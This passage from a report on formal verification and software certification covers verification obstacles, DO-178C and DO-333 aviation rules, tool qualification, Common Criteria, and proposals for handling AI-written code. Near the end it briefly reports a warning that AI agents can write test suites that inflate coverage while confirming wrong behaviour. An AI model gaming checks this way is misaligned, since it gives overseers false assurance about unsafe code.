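Cost looks like a minor obstacle to verification in one survey and a major one in another, but the figures aren't directly comparable. In Garavel and colleagues' survey, 27% of experts chose "too costly, with no perceived immediate added value" from a list of obstacles. In the interviews, 10 of 29 people raised the balance of costs and benefits, and one called verification "ridiculously expensive". Interviewees chose what to talk about, so those who didn't mention cost may still have thought it too high.

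The surveys' findings also differ on proof maintenance. Gleirscher and Marmsoler's respondents rated it the least difficult of the obstacles listed, while 12 of the 29 interviewees raised it as a problem. Much of the difference probably comes from the methods people used. Among Gleirscher and Marmsoler's practitioners, users of theorem proving were among those who most often called maintenance a tough problem, while users of model checking, which is more automatic, did so less often. Experience with seL4 and Project Everest also suggests that maintaining proofs is a problem.

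AI could help most with the lack of expertise, which 19 of the 29 interviewees named as a barrier. Eight hoped that AI would write specifications or proofs. *Formal Modeling in Software Engineering with LLMs* (2026), a review of research, likewise expects language models to make formal methods accessible to engineers without specialist training. The engineer who was still learning Lean obtained four proofs in 20 minutes, which is an early sign that the eight interviewees were right about proofs.

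Other obstacles would remain even if proofs took no effort to produce. Eleven interviewees said that verification works only where the requirements are well defined, and one described turning a user's intention into words or logic as "the bottleneck". Fifteen found it hard to discuss verification with people outside the field. One recalled engineers who refused to accept automatically generated code, despite its proofs, because it looked horrible. Code from an AI agent may be easier to read, but engineers would still have to be willing to maintain it.

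Of the experts surveyed by Garavel and colleagues, 47% saw certification as an obstacle, saying that standard procedures had no proper place for formal methods. Yet 97% thought that formal methods definitely or probably make certification easier. These views are compatible, since a proof may be useful evidence for an assessor even if the assessor's checklist requires something else. One expert complained that regulation "often focuses on process quality, not product quality". Gleirscher and Marmsoler note that safety standards don't require formal methods even for the most critical systems, and they found that regulators gave people little reason to use them.

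### How aviation approves software

DO-178C, from the standards bodies RTCA and EUROCAE, is the main guidance for approving aircraft software. It sorts software into five levels by the harm a failure could do, from A (a crash) to E (no effect on safety). At the higher levels, developers must meet more objectives and have more of their work checked by someone else. They must also trace each requirement to the code that implements it and to the evidence that the code is correct.

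These rules concentrate on how developers work because testing alone can't show that a system is safe enough. According to *Bounding the Black Box* (2026), a function such as flight control may fail at most once in a billion hours. If failures occur at a constant rate λ, the chance of seeing none in t hours is:

e^(−λt)

To be 95% confident of meeting a target failure rate of 10⁻⁹ per hour, a developer would need about three billion hours, or 340,000 years, of testing without a failure. The target applies to the whole function, including its hardware, and DO-178C doesn't assign a failure rate to software.

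*Bounding the Black Box* reports that no recorded crash of a commercial aircraft has been attributed to a failure in software certified this way. That record depends on what counts as a software failure. In the Boeing 737 MAX crashes of 2018 and 2019, flight-control software repeatedly pushed the nose down in response to a faulty sensor. By most accounts, the code met its requirements but the requirements were dangerous, so a proof that the code met them would not have prevented the crashes.

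### Which tests a proof can replace

DO-333, the formal-methods supplement to DO-178C, lets developers use proofs in place of some tests and reviews. Suppose level A software uses the function from the first section to find the largest of several sensor readings.

Without a proof, the developer derives tests from the requirements and then measures structural coverage, or how thoroughly those tests exercised the code. At level A, the tests must make every decision in the code come out both true and false, and show that each condition within a decision can change the outcome on its own.

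Full coverage can still miss a bug. The faulty version of the function stops one element too early. Given the list 3, 9, 2, 1, it makes two kinds of decision:

- It continues the loop twice and then stops.
- It replaces 3 with 9, then keeps 9 when it meets 2.

Each decision has evaluated to both true and false, and each contains only one condition, so this single test achieves the coverage that level A requires. The function also returns the right answer, 9. But an attempted proof would fail and expose the fault, as in the first section.

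| Evidence normally required | If the developer has a proof |
|---|---|
| Tests with normal inputs | The proof can replace them |
| Tests with abnormal inputs | The proof can replace them if the specification covers those inputs |
| Structural coverage | Other checks can replace it |
| Tests on the aircraft's own type of computer | Still required |

The specification requires n ≥ 1 (second row), so the proof doesn't apply to an empty list, which the function might receive if every sensor failed. The developer must either prove that the rest of the program never passes it an empty list, or specify a safe response to one and prove that the function gives it.

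Measuring coverage also helps to reveal code that isn't tied to any requirement. A developer who replaces those measurements must therefore show in another way that the proof covers each requirement in full, that the set of requirements is complete, that data doesn't flow where it shouldn't, and that the program contains no extra code. The completeness of the requirements is the hardest to establish, since it depends on what people wanted. A check like DafnyCert's, which tests whether a specification allows only one answer, could help with a function like this one.

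The developer must also show that the notation has an exact mathematical meaning and that the proof method is sound, and must justify every assumption. Philipp's trust manifest similarly lists what a proof assumes without proof. A reviewer has to confirm that the formal postcondition means the same as the written requirement. The developer also has to show that compilation preserves the proved property, and CompCert's theorem could support that argument.

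The idea predates the supplement. Airbus had already replaced some tests of individual functions with proofs in software for the A380.

### Whether the tools need approval

Under DO-178C, if a tool replaces or automates a required step and nobody verifies its output, developers must qualify the tool by providing evidence of its reliability. DO-330 describes the evidence needed for five qualification levels, of which level 1 is the strictest. A program that generates level A code needs level 1 if nobody checks the code. A proof checker can't put an error into the aircraft's software but can fail to detect one, so it normally needs level 5, or level 4 if the team also uses its results to justify skipping other work.

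RTCA published all these documents in 2011, so they don't mention language models. Their general rule still suggests how a project with AI agents could fit:

| Tool | What checks its output | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| Agent that writes code | The proof, reviews and remaining tests | No qualification |
| Agent that writes proofs | The proof checker | No qualification |
| Agent that writes specifications | A human reviewer | No qualification if the review is thorough |
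| Proof checker | Usually nothing | Level 5 or level 4 |

This arrangement suits AI because nobody has to show that the language model is reliable. Without those checks, the agent that writes the code would need level 1, which requires tests of a tool's internal structure and a detailed account of how the tool is meant to work. It is hard to see how anyone could provide these for a large neural network.

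Level 5 may be too lenient for the proof checker. It mainly requires the team to state what the tool should do and test that it does. Ordinary tests would probably have missed the Lean kernel bugs of 2026, which people found by constructing unusual inputs. DO-333 separately requires an argument that the method is sound, but a program can implement a sound method incorrectly. An authority would have good reason to ask for a second, verified kernel when an unsupervised agent has written the proof.

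DO-178C's independence rules let a tool do the work of an independent human verifier, so a proof checker easily fits them. But a second copy of the same AI model is doubtful as an independent reviewer of a specification, because it may share the first copy's misreadings.

A program proven functionally correct can still fail on other grounds, such as violating a coding standard, which DO-178C requires teams to define and follow. *Comparative Analysis of the Code Generated by Popular Large Language Models (LLMs)* (2025) therefore checked whether programs from five AI systems complied with MISRA C++, a widely used set of coding rules.

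### Whether authorities have room for AI-written code

Wei, Zhu and colleagues (2026) write in *Formal-Method-Guided Vibe Coding* that accepting AI-written code with minimal review "offers no path to certification" under DO-178C, or under IEC 61508 or ISO 26262, the corresponding standards for industrial equipment and cars. That judgement is fair, but the objection is to missing evidence, which a team could supply whether a person or an AI wrote the code.

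Wei and colleagues also point out that industrial developers rarely use Dafny, Verus or Lean. Their system, FORGE, instead checks AI-written Java using established modelling tools. They describe the results as "standards-relevant" evidence and a step towards certification.

Regulators' recent work on AI has mostly concerned AI that runs inside a product, rather than ordinary code written by an AI agent. In November 2025, for example, the European aviation regulator EASA published a proposal on the trustworthiness of machine-learning systems. A developer of AI-written code would have to rely on the general rules, and an authority could apply them more strictly than the interpretation in the table above.

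### Security certificates

The Common Criteria are international rules for evaluating the security of products such as smart cards and operating systems. A laboratory examines the product, and a national authority issues the certificate. The rules define seven assurance levels and, unlike the safety standards, require formal methods at the top.

Level 7, called "formally verified design and tested", requires a formal model of the security policy and formal descriptions of the product's functions and high-level design. The developer has to prove that these descriptions agree. For the code, the rules require only a demonstration, not a proof, that it corresponds to the design, and the evaluators inspect that demonstration. seL4's proofs go further and extend to the C code and, on some processors, the machine code.

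A product could therefore reach the highest level with AI-written code that has no proof. Even a complete proof of the code wouldn't be enough for a certificate, because evaluators also examine how the developer protects the development site, delivers the product and handles changes, and they try to break into the product themselves. The certificate covers a particular version, and the developer has to have later changes assessed, so certification suits a smart card better than a program that agents rewrite every week.

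### Proposals for more code than people can review

*Beyond Code* (Burns, Elbaum and colleagues, 2026) reports the conclusions of a February 2026 workshop held by the Computing Community Consortium, which helps set priorities for US computing research. It cites surveys from 2025 in which 83.5% to 90% of developers used AI in their work. Like GitHub Next, it concludes that reviewers can't keep up with the code AI produces. It adds that the reasons behind design decisions disappear because nobody made those decisions deliberately.

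They also warn that agents can write large test suites that raise coverage while confirming the wrong behaviour. DO-178C offers some protection because it requires developers to derive tests from the requirements rather than the code. That protection is weaker if an agent also wrote the requirements.

One of their main recommendations is to develop new AI models that produce code together with formal proofs. Later experiments suggest that existing general-purpose models can already do much of this, at least for small programs with clear specifications. Burns and colleagues also recommend that AI systems question users about what they want, which better provers can't establish, and record how each wish became a specification and then code. Such a record would also supply part of the traceability that DO-178C requires.

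Enyedi proposes limiting what needs review. AI agents would build critical software only from modules in a repository that people had certified. Each module would pass through four stages:

1. Automatic checks confirm where the module came from, what it depends on and whether others can rebuild it.
2. Human auditors look for security problems.
3. The module runs in an isolated environment, where testers compare its behaviour with what they expected.
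4. The repository assigns an assurance level and publishes the module with a contract that software can read.

Higher certification levels could require formal proofs. Enyedi cites a benchmark in which leading agents produced working code for about 61% of tasks, but only 10.5% of the results were also secure. Reusing certified modules would mean agents write less new code that could contain security flaws, and many projects could share the cost of each review.

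The repository is only a proposal, and Enyedi leaves open how human reviewers could certify thousands of modules. Agents would still write the code that connects them. In the bug studies, most defects were in unverified code alongside verified code, so each module's contract would need to be precise enough for a verifier to check every call to it.

The proposal does address attacks that proofs about source code can't stop. In 2024, engineers discovered a backdoor in XZ Utils, a compression library on which nearly 30,000 Debian and Ubuntu packages depend. An attacker had spent years gaining the project's trust, then hid malicious code in test files and changed the build process to include it. Enyedi argues that running the library in isolation would have helped stop this. That seems doubtful, because the backdoor ran only commands signed with the attacker's secret key. A verified record of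 where each release came from would probably have been more useful, since part of the malicious build code was in the released package but not in the public source repository.
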